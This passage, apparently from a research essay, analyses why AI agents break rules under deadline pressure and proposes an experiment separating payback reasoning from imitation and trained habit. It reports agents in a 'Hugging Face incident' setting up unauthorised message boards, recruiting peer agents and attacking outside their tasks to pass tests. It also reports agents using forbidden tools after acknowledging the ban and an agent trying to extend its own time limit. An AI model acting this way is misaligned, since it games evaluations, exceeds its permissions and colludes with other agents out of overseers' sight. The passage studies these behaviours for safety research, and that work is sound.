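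(These running times are different from METR's time-horizon figures, which measure how long a task would take a skilled person. An agent might finish a day's human work in an hour, or spend days on a task and fail, so those figures can't be compared directly with a payback time.)

Each agent had a limited budget, which affected how the agents divided the work. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more budget left. Other agents looked for recruits with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruiter argued that an agent that had already seen the answer improperly had no score left to lose.

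This resembles a late gamble, since the recruits had little to lose. But an agent that wanted only to pass its own test would have no reason to sacrifice itself for the others. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", which the goal of succeeding by a deadline doesn't explain. Many of the most important agents also stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably because of something outside their control. METR didn't carefully investigate what agents did when their budgets were about to run out, so the incident is poor evidence about behaviour near a deadline.

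METR's conclusion about motive depends on the agents' written reasoning. Its staff had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read them. They warn that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That is accurate if the tasks' goal was for the agents to show hacking skill in the intended way. But METR's evidence suggests that the agents were trying to get a passing score, in which case the attack served their goal, at least as they understood their situation.

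### Other explanations

Agents might behave in these ways because they are imitating people, without working out what a resource is worth before a deadline. Language models learn from human writing, in which people under pressure often cut corners, so an urgent message may prompt a model to do the same. The effect of the vague reminder in the negotiations fits this explanation. So does a result from Sehwag and colleagues. When they gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but left the warnings and consequences unchanged, average use under pressure rose from 46.9 to 64.2 percent. An agent that planned only to finish the task would have used the tools equally often under either set of names.

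*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) could test whether models imitate human reactions to pressure. It asks seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whether they would take shortcuts under time pressure, under three other kinds of pressure and under none. Each model answers either as itself or after being told to assume that it has human-like impulses such as stress. If imitation matters, pressure should have more effect after that instruction. In a pilot, models chose a shortcut in only 2 of 136 answers, so the researchers switched to less clear-cut shortcuts. The experiment measures what models say they would do, which can be a poor guide to what they actually do. In PropensityBench, models said more than 99 percent of the time that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tools, but sometimes used them anyway.

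Training may also have taught agents to pass tests by whatever method works. An agent with this habit would look for a way round an impossible task whether it had an hour or a month. Researchers told METR that the models in the Hugging Face incident had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One also said that training had taught agents to collaborate in some situations. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a related problem, in which training for helpfulness competes with training for safety and can override it. The explanation from learned habit partly overlaps with the incentive account, because rewarding success by the end of an episode can produce an agent that aims to succeed by a deadline. The two differ over whether the agent considers how much time is left.

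Unclear instructions explain some incidents well, such as the AI Scientist's attempt to extend its own time limit. They don't explain the results of PropensityBench, where the instructions named the forbidden tool, or the Hugging Face attack, which agents recognised as outside their task. But agents may stop following even clear rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that agents followed constraints less reliably when the task took longer or their tools malfunctioned. An agent might therefore break more rules on a long job because it has stopped attending to them, not because it has had time to profit from breaking them. To measure the effect of instructions, *Propensity Inference* (2026) varies them from encouraging agents not to feel constrained by norms to listing forbidden behaviour in detail.

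### An experiment on deadlines and payback

A direct test would keep the task the same and separately vary the deadline and how long extra resources take to make up for the time spent getting them. Suppose an agent has to find a password and can search once per turn. On the first turn only, it can start setting up a second machine. It can't search during the setup, but afterwards it can search twice per turn. The setup takes one, two or four turns, and the deadline is three, six or twelve turns away.

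Without the second machine, the agent gets one search per turn. The table shows how many searches it gets if it sets up the machine first, and whether that is worthwhile.

| Deadline | Searches without the machine | One-turn setup | Two-turn setup | Four-turn setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 turns | 3 | 4, worthwhile | 2, not worthwhile | 0, not worthwhile |
| 6 turns | 6 | 10, worthwhile | 8, worthwhile | 4, not worthwhile |
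| 12 turns | 12 | 22, worthwhile | 20, worthwhile | 16, worthwhile |

After a two-turn setup, the faster search takes another two turns to make up the lost time, so the machine is worthwhile only if the deadline is more than four turns away. The threshold is two turns for the one-turn setup and eight turns for the four-turn setup. If agents follow the payback account, they should start choosing the machine once the deadline is further away than these thresholds.

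The other explanations predict different patterns. If agents grab resources because a short deadline makes them act like people under stress, they should choose the machine more often when the deadline is short, even when the machine can't help. If training has taught them to take any useful-looking tool, they may choose it in all nine cases. An agent that ignores time would choose it equally often under every deadline.

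Since agents handle turns better than minutes, the deadline should be a number of turns, with a countdown. The wording should be equally calm for every deadline, and a separate set of runs could add an urgent reminder to each. Agents may forget their instructions in longer runs, so measuring only the choice on the first turn would keep this from affecting the result. Researchers should separately ask each model which option gives more searches, because a wrong choice may be an arithmetic mistake, as it may have been in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' coin game.

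The agent should first have permission to use the second machine, so that the experiment tests only whether it can tell when setting up the machine is worth the time. The researchers could then forbid the machine and add a 10 percent chance that taking it ends the task. Suppose setup takes two turns and each search is as likely to succeed as a day of searching in the password example. An agent that cared only about finding the password would leave the machine alone if it had three turns, take it if it had six or forty, and leave it alone again if it had sixty, when searching without it would succeed 95 percent of the time. If agents took the permitted machine when it was worthwhile but refused the forbidden one under every deadline, the prohibition would be restraining them even when breaking it would help them succeed.
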